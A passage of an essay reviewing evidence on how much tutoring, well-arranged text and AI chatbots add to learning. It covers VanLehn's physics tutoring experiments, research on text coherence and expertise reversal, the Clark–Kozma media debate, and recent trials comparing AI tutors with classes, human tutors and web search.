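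For the last two experiments the researchers rewrote everything for novices. They cut the material to four questions and fewer principles, and taught the prerequisites beforehand in seven short lessons with exercises. They left out human tutors, because a human would probably have gone back over the prerequisites with anyone who was struggling, and the text could not. They also added a group who read the questions, the written lessons and the model answers but wrote no essays during the main training. (A software fault spoiled the Why2-Atlas data in Experiment 6, so Experiment 7 repeated that comparison and the researchers pooled the results.)

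The advantage of tutoring almost disappeared. Adjusted multiple-choice scores ranged from 47 percent for AutoTutor to 53 percent for the students who only read. Why2-Atlas beat the written lessons on a fill-in-the-blanks test, but not on the multiple-choice or essay tests. The tests before and after training contained different questions and there was no untaught group, so it is hard to know how much students learned from the main training. The four groups could have scored about the same because they all learned little from it.

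VanLehn and colleagues explain the whole series with the zone of proximal development, a term from developmental psychology for the range of tasks that a learner can manage with help but not alone. On this account, a tutor adds a lot when a text is somewhat beyond the students and nothing when they can follow it by themselves. The explanation fits all the results, but the researchers judged how hard each set of materials was for each group after they knew the scores, and did not measure difficulty separately.

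VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues had explained Experiment 5 differently in an earlier conference paper, *When is Reading Just as Effective as One-on-One Interactive Human Tutoring?* (2005). They suggested that all the novices were learning more slowly from the text than from the tutor, but that five questions were too few for the gap to show except among the weakest. If so, tutoring would have produced better results for all the novices had the training gone on longer. On the later account, the stronger novices could manage alone and would have gained nothing from tutoring. Nobody can tell from these data which explanation is right, and the difference matters for tasks that take weeks instead of an hour.

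### The text that matched the tutors

Experiment 1 does not show that a book is as good as a tutor, because its lessons were very unlike an ordinary book. To prepare them, the researchers collected written answers from 120 students and four experts and studied transcripts of a physicist tutoring students on the same problems. From these they listed the points a good answer to each question should contain and the misconceptions students were likely to have, nearly five of each per question. They tried out the lessons on students with the same background as the eventual readers. Each lesson dealt with a question the reader had just attempted and made its main points several times in different words.

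A tutor normally has to find out in conversation what students leave out, what they wrongly believe and how much they already know. Here the researchers had found this out in advance for typical students and used it to write the lessons. The lessons might be called fitted texts, meaning texts written for a particular task and for readers at a particular level. The researchers had already done the integration described earlier, and adding interaction gained little.

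The textbook in Experiment 2 was not fitted in this way, and its readers appear to have learned less than readers of the fitted text. No experiment randomly assigned students to one text or the other, but both texts can be compared with AutoTutor, which similar students used in Experiments 1 and 2 with about the same scores (76 and 73 percent). Readers of the fitted text scored 3 points above AutoTutor users in Experiment 1, while readers of the textbook scored 12 points below them in Experiment 2. That puts the fitted text about 15 points ahead, or roughly one SD. The difference would be only about 6 points if based on Experiment 3, where readers of the fitted text scored 6 points below AutoTutor users.

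The textbook readers were at a disadvantage in other ways too, which makes the cause of the gap hard to identify. They wrote no practice essays, and they spent 80 minutes reading, while the AutoTutor students spent 126 minutes on the questions. A text-analysis program rated the textbook passages less coherent than the fitted lessons on all eight measures, although the two were equally easy to read by standard formulas. The textbook also mostly introduced principles, whereas the lessons and the tests were about applying them.

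Lack of time can't explain why textbook readers did worse than readers of the fitted text, because the fitted text's readers in Experiment 1 needed only 61 minutes, including the essays. Lack of writing also looks doubtful, since the novices in Experiment 6 who wrote no essays did as well as those who wrote them. But those novices had practised answering questions in their preparatory lessons and had a text designed for them, so someone reading a less suitable book might need the essays to stay alert. Coherence and emphasis are the likelier causes, and both depend on how an author selects and arranges facts.

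The earlier AutoTutor studies of computer literacy give some support to this interpretation. The tutor beat the textbook by a much smaller margin in those studies, between 0.2 and 0.3 SD on questions that required deeper understanding. According to VanLehn and colleagues, readers did better and the margin shrank when researchers removed the parts of the textbook unrelated to what AutoTutor taught.

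All the physics in the fitted lessons was standard textbook material, yet students who read the textbook made no measurable progress, even though they spent more time than the fitted lessons took. This counts against the repackaging claim, which would imply that the lessons offered only convenience and that students would have learned the same physics from the textbook a little later. The textbook readers might have learned it with several more days and a strong reason to persist, which paid volunteers in a laboratory did not have. Experiments this short provide little evidence about readers who have both.

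### Other tests of conversation against text

VanLehn and colleagues also reviewed more than a dozen earlier experiments and found a rough pattern. Tutored students usually learned more than students who only read a text or sat through a lecture or demonstration, as in David Wood's block-building studies with young children. They usually learned about as much as students who also solved problems or answered questions.

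Martha Evens and Joel Michael studied students learning to predict how the heart and circulation respond to medical events. Students taught by expert human tutors did better than students who read a text the tutors had written to cover what they normally taught. This is evidence against the view that a fitted text is always enough, but the readers had no practice at making predictions, which was what the test required. Evens and Michael later compared two computer tutors that both provided this practice. One corrected wrong predictions with a printed explanation and the other with a dialogue, and the results did not differ significantly.

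Getting students to talk more does not seem to increase learning, either. Michelene Chi and colleagues (2001) first let tutors teach in their own way, and the tutors did most of the talking. They then trained the same tutors to prompt instead of explain. Students then did most of the talking, but learned no more than when the tutors taught in their own way. Students who participate more in tutoring sessions do tend to learn more, but this may be because keen or articulate students talk more and learn more.

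Scotty Craig and colleagues (2006) found that students learned as much from passively watching a computer tutor as from working with it. The watchers saw the tutor deliver everything it could have said as a lecture. When the researchers added probing questions to the lecture, the watchers learned more than the tutored students, even though the watchers never had to answer. In two earlier experiments, reported in *Vicarious learning* (Driscoll, Craig and colleagues, 2003), students overheard a virtual tutor speak the same words with or without a virtual pupil asking deep questions. Students who heard the questions later wrote more relevant material about the topic. The questions may have carried some information of their own, but it seems an author can put part of what is useful in a dialogue onto the page.

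Other results favour conversation. In a 2005 experiment by Chad Lane and VanLehn, beginners in programming either planned a program in dialogue with a computer tutor or read a text with the same content. The tutored students became better at composing designs, although some other measures showed no difference. Designing a program is more open-ended than explaining a collision, and a textbook writer may find it harder to anticipate everything a beginner will get wrong.

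The rough pattern about practice does not fit the seven physics experiments very well, as VanLehn and colleagues acknowledge. Novices who only read in Experiment 6 did no worse than tutored ones, while readers in Experiment 4 fell behind tutored students despite writing essays throughout. In both cases, how well the text suited the reader predicted the result better. This evidence comes from college students taught one subject for a few hours, and the researchers asked for tests in real courses before anyone generalised from it.

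### VanLehn's review of human and computer tutors

In 2011 VanLehn published a larger review of experiments on human and computer tutoring. He sorted computer tutors by how finely they respond to the student. Answer-based tutors give feedback only on the final answer, step-based tutors respond to each step of the working, and substep-based tutors discuss the reasoning within a step, usually in ordinary language. Many people expected finer interaction to produce more learning, and human tutors to produce the most. The slides for his later talk, *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, give the review's averages ("ITS" stands for intelligent tutoring systems).

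| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect (SD) | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based against no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Answer-based against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Human tutor against step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Substep-based against step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
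| Human tutor against substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

VanLehn concluded that the benefit of interaction levels off. Feedback on each step helps more than feedback on the answer alone, but finer-grained conversation, even with a human, adds little. The 0.40 for substep-based tutors is lower, but it comes from different experiments with different comparison groups, so it doesn't show that they are less effective. In direct comparisons, they did slightly better than step-based tutors, though never reliably.

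His slides include a small example of how much content control can matter. A physics program called Andes responded to conceptual errors with about a paragraph of text, and a modified version held a dialogue instead. The dialogue version did better in the first study, but the researchers had not properly controlled the content. In three later studies, with 12 to 26 students each, it matched the original twice and did slightly worse once.

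The effect of 0.79 SD for human tutors is far below Bloom's two SDs but still large. The review's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013), defines "no tutoring" as instruction that teaches the same content without a tutor. The 0.79 therefore appears to be the figure relevant to the tutoring reply, since it measures the gain from a tutor over the same information without one. But it is based on only ten effects, and "the same content" can be a loose standard. For example, on a slide about the physics experiments, VanLehn labels the ordinary textbook "no tutor", although it differed from the tutors' material in emphasis and coherence.

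*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a meta-analysis of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching, but the gain depended heavily on whether the evaluators wrote the test themselves or used a standardized one. Bloom's critics found the same dependence with human tutors.

VanLehn's slides list the fitted lessons from the physics experiments as a step-based tutor, although, according to the 2007 paper, the software gave every student the same text regardless of what they had written. If the review classifies them the same way, part of its evidence that step-based tutors are about as good as human tutors is evidence that well-fitted text can be about as good as a human tutor.

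## How selecting and arranging the same facts changes learning

In the physics experiments, a text fitted to its readers seemed to teach more than a standard textbook, but the comparison was indirect. Other researchers have varied the arrangement while keeping the information the same or nearly so. If integration adds nothing, readers should learn the same things from each version.

### One bookcase and three manuals

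Suppose someone buys a second-hand bookcase in pieces and finds three documents about it online. The manufacturer's booklet covers six models and has a glossary at the back. A parts list gives every piece a letter but does not show where it goes. A joiner's guide explains the assembly but skips the basics and mentions only at the end that the shelves have to go in before the back panel. Together, the documents contain everything the buyer needs.

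A friend who knew furniture could turn these pages into one good guide without adding a single fact. She would keep the pages about the right model and drop those about the other five. She would join the parts list to the drawing by writing each part's letter where the part goes. She would put the steps in order, so that the reader learned about the back panel before needing it. She would also match the guide to the reader's level, moving the glossary's explanation of a cam lock (a metal disc that turns to grip a screw) into the main text for a beginner and leaving it out for someone who had built ten bookcases. Integration consists of these four operations, and researchers have studied each one.

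### Selecting what is relevant

Textbook authors surround their main points with examples, restatements and background, which researchers call elaborations. In 1980 the psychologists Lynne Reder and John Anderson compared students who read textbook chapters with students who read much shorter summaries of them. The summary readers remembered the main points at least as well, and often better. In later experiments with textbook passages, students learned about equally from the full and shortened versions, so cutting the elaborations saved time but did not raise scores.

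Some elaborations are worth keeping. Reder, Davida Charney and Kim Morgan tested manuals for people learning to use a personal computer, and found that examples of correctly typed commands helped readers do the tasks, while extra explanation of the concepts did not. Good selection therefore depends on knowing what the reader is going to do. It also takes some knowledge of the subject, so a beginner would struggle to do it alone.

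By itself, this evidence mostly fits the sceptics' view that a good summary saves a bit of time.

### Joining scattered pieces

The evidence for putting related words and pictures together is stronger. Geometry books often print the steps of a proof below the diagram, so the reader has to look back and forth to find the angle each step refers to. If each step is written next to its angle, the reader doesn't have to search. People learn less when they have to match up separated words and pictures, a finding called the split-attention effect.

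Paul Ginns's 2006 meta-analysis of this effect found that presenting related information together raised scores by 0.78 SD when the material was complex, meaning learners had to consider many connected elements at once. With simple material the gain was 0.28 SD, too small to rule out chance. Cenkci and Schroeder combined the research again in *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (2018). According to Zhang (2024), the two meta-analyses confirm that the effect holds across various topics and disciplines. The 0.78 SD gain is about the same as the average gain VanLehn found for human tutoring over no tutoring, though the tests and learners were different.

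The usual explanation is that searching and matching use up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and leave less for understanding. But Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, wrote that the cause of the effect was still unclear. The cause matters for the repackaging claim because readers could make up for the difference with more time if separated material only slows them down, but extra time would help less if they lose track of the explanation and misunderstand it.

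Readers in these experiments had all the information in front of them and knew that it belonged together, but someone reading several documents may not notice the connection. Barbara Hayes-Roth and Perry Thorndyke found in 1979 that people were more likely to combine related facts they had read when the facts shared wording. In the bookcase example, a buyer could easily miss that the "upright" in one document is the "side panel" in another.

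Comparing documents is also a skill that many readers lack. In 1991 Sam Wineburg asked eight historians and eight high-school students to think aloud while reading documents about the 1775 battle of Lexington. The historians, including those who did not specialise in American history, checked who had written each document and compared the accounts. The students mostly read each document separately, as they might read a textbook. Sixteen people are too few for a precise estimate, and historians differ from teenagers in many ways, but the students had the same documents and still made fewer connections between them.

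### Putting the pieces in order

Experiments on interleaving change only the order in which students study the same material. For example, one group might study several paintings by one artist, then several by another, while a second group studies the same paintings mixed together. Both groups then try to identify the artists of paintings they have not seen before. Across many such experiments, mixing raised scores by an average of 0.42 SD. The gain was 0.67 SD for paintings and 0.34 SD for mathematical tasks. With lists of words, however, students scored 0.39 SD higher when they studied one category at a time, and with explanatory texts the average difference was not reliable.

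Order alone can therefore make a real difference, but no single order is best for everything. The result for explanatory texts was weak, so shuffling the paragraphs of a manual may not have a comparable effect.

Research on text coherence, or how clearly the parts of a text connect, is closer to what someone explaining a subject does. Long (2006) describes the usual edits: clarifying what each pronoun refers to, defining unknown words, linking sentences, stating the theme and adding background that the original author left out. These edits have improved comprehension in children and adults.

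However, coherence edits also add information, such as definitions that are in any dictionary but new to the reader. These additions may account for much of the benefit. In a study of fourth graders, McNamara found that adding cues to how sentences connect, without adding explanations, was unlikely to be enough to help young readers with a challenging text. The results of coherence edits are therefore weak evidence that arrangement alone matters. They are better evidence against the repackaging claim, because the added background was public knowledge and readers still did better when an editor put it where they needed it.

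### Matching the reader's level

The effect of coherence also depends on what the reader already knows. McNamara and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better*, gave junior high school students different versions of a biology text and tested them with recall, written questions and a task in which they sorted key words. In the first experiment, students did better with a text that was coherent overall and explained more. The second experiment used four versions and considered the students' background knowledge. Students who knew little about the subject benefited from the coherent text, but those who knew more seemed to understand the subject more deeply after reading the less coherent one. The researchers argued that gaps in a text force knowledgeable readers to work out the connections for themselves. Long doubts that the evidence clearly supports this benefit for knowledgeable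 readers, but the evidence that coherent texts help beginners is stronger.

Voss and Silfies (1996), in *Learning from History Text*, found that how much students learned from a history text depended on what they already knew if the text left causes unstated, and on how well they could read if it spelled the causes out. The fuller explanation apparently replaced some of the background knowledge readers would otherwise have needed.

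Help that benefits novices sometimes does nothing for experts or even hinders them, a pattern researchers call the expertise reversal effect. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, Slava Kalyuga explains it through working memory. Guidance spares novices from holding too much in mind, but experts already have their own way of organising the subject, and reading guidance they don't need takes effort. Kalyuga and colleagues found that explanations built into a wiring diagram helped novice trainee electricians, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone.

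A recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod supports the effect with 176 effect sizes from 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain blog post about the meta-analysis, also suggests that motivation may play a part, since extra support can make a beginner feel more capable and an expert feel less free.

Because of the expertise reversal effect, the average uplift measured in a trial of both beginners and experts could be small even if the beginners gained a lot. The physics experiments fit this pattern, because tutoring helped most when the lessons were too hard for the students. No single explanation suits every reader, so much of the value of integration depends on the explainer knowing who the reader is.

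### Clark, Kozma and the delivery truck

Education researchers have had their own version of the repackaging argument. In 1983 Richard Clark reviewed studies that compared newer media, such as computers, with traditional teaching, and concluded that media do not influence learning under any conditions. He called them "mere vehicles" for instruction, which affect achievement no more than the truck that delivers groceries affects nutrition. He advised researchers to stop running such comparisons (Thompson, 2017, *The “Media Debate”*).

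Clark thought that when students learned more from a new medium, the cause was the content or teaching method that came with it. For "method" he adopted a definition by Gavriel Salomon that begins with "any way to shape information" and covers anything that prompts, replaces or makes up for the thinking a learner needs to do. Selecting, joining, ordering and matching all fit that definition, so Clark's point differs from the similar-sounding claim that AI only repackages information. He could agree that students learn more from a well-arranged guide than from three scattered manuals, and still insist that they would learn just as much from the guide on paper as on a screen.

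Clark later proposed a test of whether a medium matters. If another medium could produce the same learning, the cause must be something the two share, and a designer should choose the cheaper one. He challenged his critics to find one case in which no substitute would work. The test closely resembles 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution, but a substitute that exists somewhere may not be available to a particular person. A patient expert could replace a chatbot that answers a beginner's questions, so by Clark's test the chatbot itself would not be the cause of the learning. A beginner who doesn't know any experts would still be better off with the chatbot, and that gain counts as uplift.

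Robert Kozma (1994), in *Will Media Influence Learning?*, replied that method and medium are hard to separate, because what a medium can do determines which methods a teacher can use. He pointed to ThinkerTools, a computer program in which students pushed a dot with a joystick and watched it move according to Newton's laws. A book cannot show what happens when the reader pushes something. Forty-two sixth graders used the program in their daily science class for two months. They then predicted the effects of forces better than high-school students about six years older, who had just spent two and a half months studying mechanics from a textbook. Clark would answer that the sixth graders also made predictions, debated in groups and worked out laws for themselves. Kozma agreed that these activities contributed, but thought the computer also played a role.

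Kozma's other example supports his position less well. Students watched a video about a man who has to work out whether he can get his boat home before sunset and whether he has enough fuel and money. One group then solved that problem with a teacher's guidance. The other group practised the necessary calculations as ordinary word problems and studied a general problem-solving strategy. On a new story problem, the first group averaged 58 percent and the second 29 percent. The first group did just as well on the word problems, which only the second had practised. Both groups had seen the video, so it cannot explain the difference. The more likely cause is the teaching method, because the first group learned the skills as part of a task that needed them. The teacher's guidance may also have helped, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

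Nathan and Robinson (2001) suggest that the two sides may agree more than they appear to. Both sides believed that the way a teacher presents information affects how much people learn, and this matters more for the repackaging claim than their disagreement does.

Clark did accept, in a 1994 passage quoted by Thompson, that media affect "the cost or speed of learning". *Cognitive efficiency* (1997) builds on this, arguing that people can learn more efficiently from some media than from others, and that this is consistent with Clark's main points. Sceptics who say that a model just saves time make a similar concession. But whether saving time is only a convenience depends on the task.

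Suppose, to use invented figures, that the bookcase has twelve joints, and the buyer gets each one right 95 percent of the time with the three documents and 99 percent of the time with the friend's guide. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all twelve right first time is 54 percent with the documents and 89 percent with the guide. When a bad joint is obvious and easy to redo, the guide saves an evening at most, and a patient buyer ends up with the same bookcase either way. When the glue has already set, or nothing looks wrong until the shelves are full of books, a buyer without the guide can make up much less of the difference by being patient.

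## Trials of AI tutors and of chatbots against web search

Since 2023, researchers have compared what learners knew after studying with a language model or without one. The results range from students with the model learning twice as much to learning clearly less. Much of that variation comes from differences between the comparison groups, whose learners attended a class, got no extra teaching, had a human tutor or used a search engine, depending on the study.

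### Against a class, and against no extra teaching

Gregory Kestin, who teaches introductory physics at Harvard, ran one of the best-known trials with colleagues in autumn 2023 and published it in 2025. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, fewer than 200 students took two lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. They were randomly assigned to learn the first topic either in class or in a dorm room from a tutor built on ChatGPT, and they swapped the next week. Students took a brief test before and after each lesson, and they learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time.

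Because every student learned both ways, differences in ability between the groups can't explain the result. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked through problems together while a lecturer gave feedback. The AI tutor used the same activities, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class, so the content was close to equal. The main difference was that the AI tutor replied to each student privately and let them work at their own speed.

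A doubled gain can't be converted into an effect size without knowing how widely the scores varied. The result comes from two lessons at one very selective university, and students were tested right after the teaching, when scores are easiest to raise. The trial also had no group that read the activities, solutions and feedback notes as a handout. In VanLehn's physics experiments, students often learned as much from a text prepared with that much care as they did from a tutor.

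The World Bank's trial in Nigeria lasted longer. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) invited first-year senior secondary students at nine public schools in Benin City to join an after-school English programme, and chose participants by lottery from the volunteers. Over six weeks in June and July 2024, the programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions in which students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt on a curriculum topic and kept them on task, but did not teach the lesson.

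Students who won a place scored 0.31 SD higher on the final assessment than those who didn't. But that assessment included questions on AI and digital skills, which the programme gave its students a chance to learn. The gain was 0.23 SD on the English questions alone, and 0.21 SD on the schools' regular third-term English exam, which covered the whole year's material. The exam result is the most persuasive because effects usually shrink when researchers move from their own test to a broad one, and the English gain barely shrank.

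The trial's weakness is that the comparison group had no after-school programme. Students in the programme attended 72 percent of the sessions on average, or about 13 hours of extra English, and the trial can't show whether 13 hours with a good textbook would have helped as much. A trial in Ghana that De Simone and colleagues describe has the same limitation. Students there who could use an AI mathematics tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 SD more than students without access.

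De Simone and colleagues equate the Nigerian gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That implies students in those schools normally progress by only 0.1 to 0.2 SD a year, so the comparison reflects slow progress in the schools as much as the effect of the chatbot. They also project a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full year of sessions, which would match Bloom's result. The projection assumes that every later session would add as much as each of the first twelve did. It also rests partly on the finding that students who came more often learned more, but keen students probably attend more and would learn more anyway.

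In the Nigerian trial, students who already did well in school gained the most from the programme. VanLehn and colleagues saw the opposite with human tutors, who helped novices more than students who already knew some physics. One possible reason is that a human tutor notices what a beginner is missing, while a chatbot mostly answers the questions a student thinks to ask. The trial did not test this explanation.

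### Against human tutors and written hints

Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) compared a model with human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Eedi runs a mathematics platform that British schools use in lessons. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 from five schools. Whenever a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 pupils, this was always a hint Eedi had written for that particular wrong answer. The other 74 got a text chat, and each time they were randomly assigned to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. A qualified teacher checked every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

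| Share of pupils who answered correctly after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question left in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row is weak evidence of learning, because the pupil had just spent a conversation on that very question. The last row is a better test, since pupils met a new topic and had to answer before getting any help. The human tutors' lead over the written hints fell from 26 percentage points in the first row to less than 5 in the last. If the answers reflect a normally distributed ability, LearnLM's 10-point lead over the hints is about a quarter of an SD, and its 5.5-point lead over the human tutors is about 0.15 SD. The lead over the human tutors is uncertain, since the team's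 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 points worse than the tutors to 12.4 points better.

The hints resemble the fitted texts in VanLehn's experiments, because Eedi wrote them in advance for mistakes it expected. Pupils who chatted with a human tutor did slightly better on the next topic than pupils who got the hints, which is therefore consistent with his results. But a hint that prompts a pupil to think again explains less than a full lesson and takes far less time than a chat, so the conditions differed in both content and time.

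The LearnLM Team acknowledge that the trial could not track LearnLM's effects over time, because the same pupils moved back and forth between the model and human tutors. The tutors also picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial would understate the difference between LearnLM and human tutors. A single multiple-choice question is also a weak measure of what a pupil has learned, and the two companies behind the trial have an interest in the product.

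The supervisors sent 74 percent of LearnLM's drafts unchanged and later found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They stepped in most often because of pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer, which left some pupils frustrated and uninterested. Some might have stopped trying without a supervisor, so the trial shows what a model and an experienced teacher can do together.

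### Against web search

In most uplift trials, the comparison group uses a search engine, so experiments comparing chatbots with web search come closest to the question behind the repackaging claim. In the newest of these, *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) found no difference between the two. They randomly assigned 194 adults to use either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed the arguments they knew, researched for as long as they liked, then listed arguments again and explained their own view.

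Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users with 2.58. On a four-point scale for reasoning, chatbot users scored 2.82 and search users 2.85. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Going by the standard errors, chatbot users could have been anywhere from 0.2 SD worse to almost 0.4 SD better than search users at producing new arguments, so the experiment can't exclude a benefit as large as that of an average human tutoring programme. Chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the task and search users five and a half.

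Yu and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would do worse. They chose topics that people from many backgrounds would know, which they concede may have left participants with little to learn. A language model counted the arguments, though its counts closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 20 responses.

Earlier experiments had found that chatbot users learned less. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, gave 91 German university students exactly 20 minutes to find out whether mineral nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk. Some used Google and the others used ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in spring 2023, when the study took place. The students then wrote a recommendation to a friend without notes. The researchers counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as that sprays are riskier because people can inhale the particles.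 Google users mentioned 1.87 points on average and ChatGPT users 1.20, a difference of about 0.7 SD.

ChatGPT users also found the task much easier. Stadler and colleagues think this is why they learned less, since they did not have to compare sources and work out how they fitted together. A statistical analysis supported this explanation, but students who reported more effort may simply have been more interested. A simpler possible explanation is that the seven points measure breadth, and someone who opens several websites may come across more separate points than someone who reads one chatbot's answer. The fixed time may also have hurt the ChatGPT group, because some of them could have finished early and forgotten details while they waited.

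In October 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported the largest set of comparisons, seven experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main ones. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. ChatGPT users spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice. Google users wrote longer advice that varied more from person to person.

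The second experiment is the most useful here because it controlled for content. Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same findings about gardening, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The summary readers again seemed to learn less. In a third experiment, both groups used Google, one with ordinary search results and the other with Google's AI summaries, and the pattern was the same.

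This appears to contradict the evidence that readers learn more when someone has selected and joined the facts for them. One reason for caution is that Hedrih describes time spent, self-reports and the advice people wrote, rather than results from a test with right and wrong answers. People who read a clear summary may feel they have learned little because reading it took so little effort. But the AI users' advice does seem to have been worse. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 independent evaluators, who didn't know the source of each piece of advice, found the AI users' advice less helpful and less informative, and were less willing to follow it.

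The difficulty of the material may explain why the two sets of results differ. McNamara's well-informed readers seemed to understand more from a text with gaps they had to fill themselves, while beginners needed the gaps filled. Most adults can follow a web page about growing vegetables. The sunscreen students knew little about nanotechnology, averaging about 3 out of 8 on a multiple-choice test where guessing would have earned 2, but plenty of websites explain sunscreen to the general public. When people can understand the sources unaided, a summary mostly removes useful practice. None of these experiments used sources that readers could barely follow, the kind of material with which VanLehn's tutors helped most.

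Melumad and Yun's participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone planting a real garden would be more likely to ask a second question or check a source. According to infoDOCKET, the researchers suggest that AI summaries may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things. Their experiments don't test this directly, because participants didn't have to plant a garden.

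Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that students' engagement with a chatbot is a poor guide to how much they learn. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) had 20 students research how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. According to its title, richer interaction "may not yet lead to better learning", but with 20 students the study could have detected only a large benefit. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites another study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than a group using traditional study methods, but scored lower on the test.

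These experiments also differ from Anthropic's uplift trials, where the group with the model could use the internet too. The chatbot users here mostly had to work without ordinary web search, so the results show how well a chatbot replaces it. A student who used both might learn more than with either alone, or might read only the chatbot's answer.

### How much of the teaching was the model's own

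Some of these results came from ordinary chatbots, and others from systems that included a good deal of teaching that people had prepared. The table covers the five trials that allow a comparison of what learners could do afterwards. A positive effect favours AI.

| Trial | Model, and when learners used it | What people added | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | ChatGPT, autumn 2023 | Correct solutions, class activities, feedback notes, rules for replying | A class | Gain more than doubled |
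| Nigerian schools | GPT-4, mid-2024 | Prompts based on the curriculum, a teacher in the room | No extra teaching | 0.23 SD in English |
| British schools | LearnLM, mid-2025 | Further training for teaching, notes on each mistake, a teacher checking every message | Human tutors | About 0.15 SD, uncertain |
| Sunscreen | GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | An introduction to the chatbot | Google | −0.7 SD |
| Familiar debates | GPT-5 mini, study published in 2026 | Nothing beyond a chat window | Web search | 0.09 SD, not reliable |

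All three trials with a positive result used a model that people had supplemented, and neither of the plain chatbots clearly helped. The supplements may have made the difference, but the plain chatbots were also compared with something different, so the table doesn't show which explains the results. A better test would assign students from the same group to either a guided or an unguided model, as *Beyond Access* (2026) did. Its guided group did best on quizzes taken without help, but the difference on the final exam was uncertain.

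The supplements matter for the tutoring reply because many of them are integration that a person did before the lesson. Kestin chose the problems, put them in order and supplied the right answers. He also told the tutor to reveal one step at a time, keep its replies to a few sentences and make students try first. Eedi had worked out which misconception lay behind each wrong answer, and LearnLM received that explanation along with the question. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject that no teacher has prepared has to rely on the model to do all of this. The Harvard and British trials are therefore good evidence that a model can deliver well-prepared teaching, but much weaker evidence that it can prepare the teaching itself.

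Kestin similarly told KQED that AI is good at introducing new material, which requires little knowledge of the student. He said a human is still better at guiding a particular student, because the human knows what that student has already learned and which comparison might help.

The age of the models limits all of these conclusions. GPT-3.5 was already out of date when Stadler and colleagues published, and it could not search the web. The Harvard students used a model that is now three years old. By the time the LearnLM trial appeared, Google was advising anyone repeating it to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, and newer models have since overtaken that one. A current model may select and order material well enough to need less preparation from a teacher, and it would make fewer mistakes. But better answers would not necessarily solve the problem that Stadler and colleagues describe, because a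 more complete answer leaves the reader even less to work out.

GPT-5 mini, the newest model in the table, did no worse than web search. This could be because models have improved enough to match web search, or equally because people learn about as much about school uniforms from any source. Repeating the sunscreen experiment with a current model would help to show which explanation is right, but nobody has done so.

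### Averages across trials

Meta-analyses of AI in education often report larger gains than these trials do. *The calculator analogy*, an article about using LLMs in learning, cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large effects on achievement. It presents these findings as provisional because the research is young and its methods vary widely.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a recent meta-analysis, combines 12 randomised trials of LLMs as personal learning aids, with 955 students in medicine, nursing and similar fields. It reports an average gain in theoretical knowledge of 0.53 SD, more than twice the English gain in Nigeria. But the average is a poor guide to what a new trial would find, because the prediction interval runs from −0.81 to 1.88 SD. If effects follow a bell curve, roughly one such programme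 in five would leave its students knowing less than the comparison group. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

The effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Of the four trials in the table above, one compared a chatbot with nothing, one compared a supervised model with qualified teachers, and two compared a chatbot with search. The average of their effect sizes, −0.06 SD, describes none of these comparisons, so it doesn't show that AI makes no difference to learning. De Simone and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Weidlich and colleagues that criticises studies of LLMs for defining their treatment and control groups poorly and for lacking objective measures of learning. If a study doesn't make clear what its control group did, readers can't tell which comparison its result belongs to.

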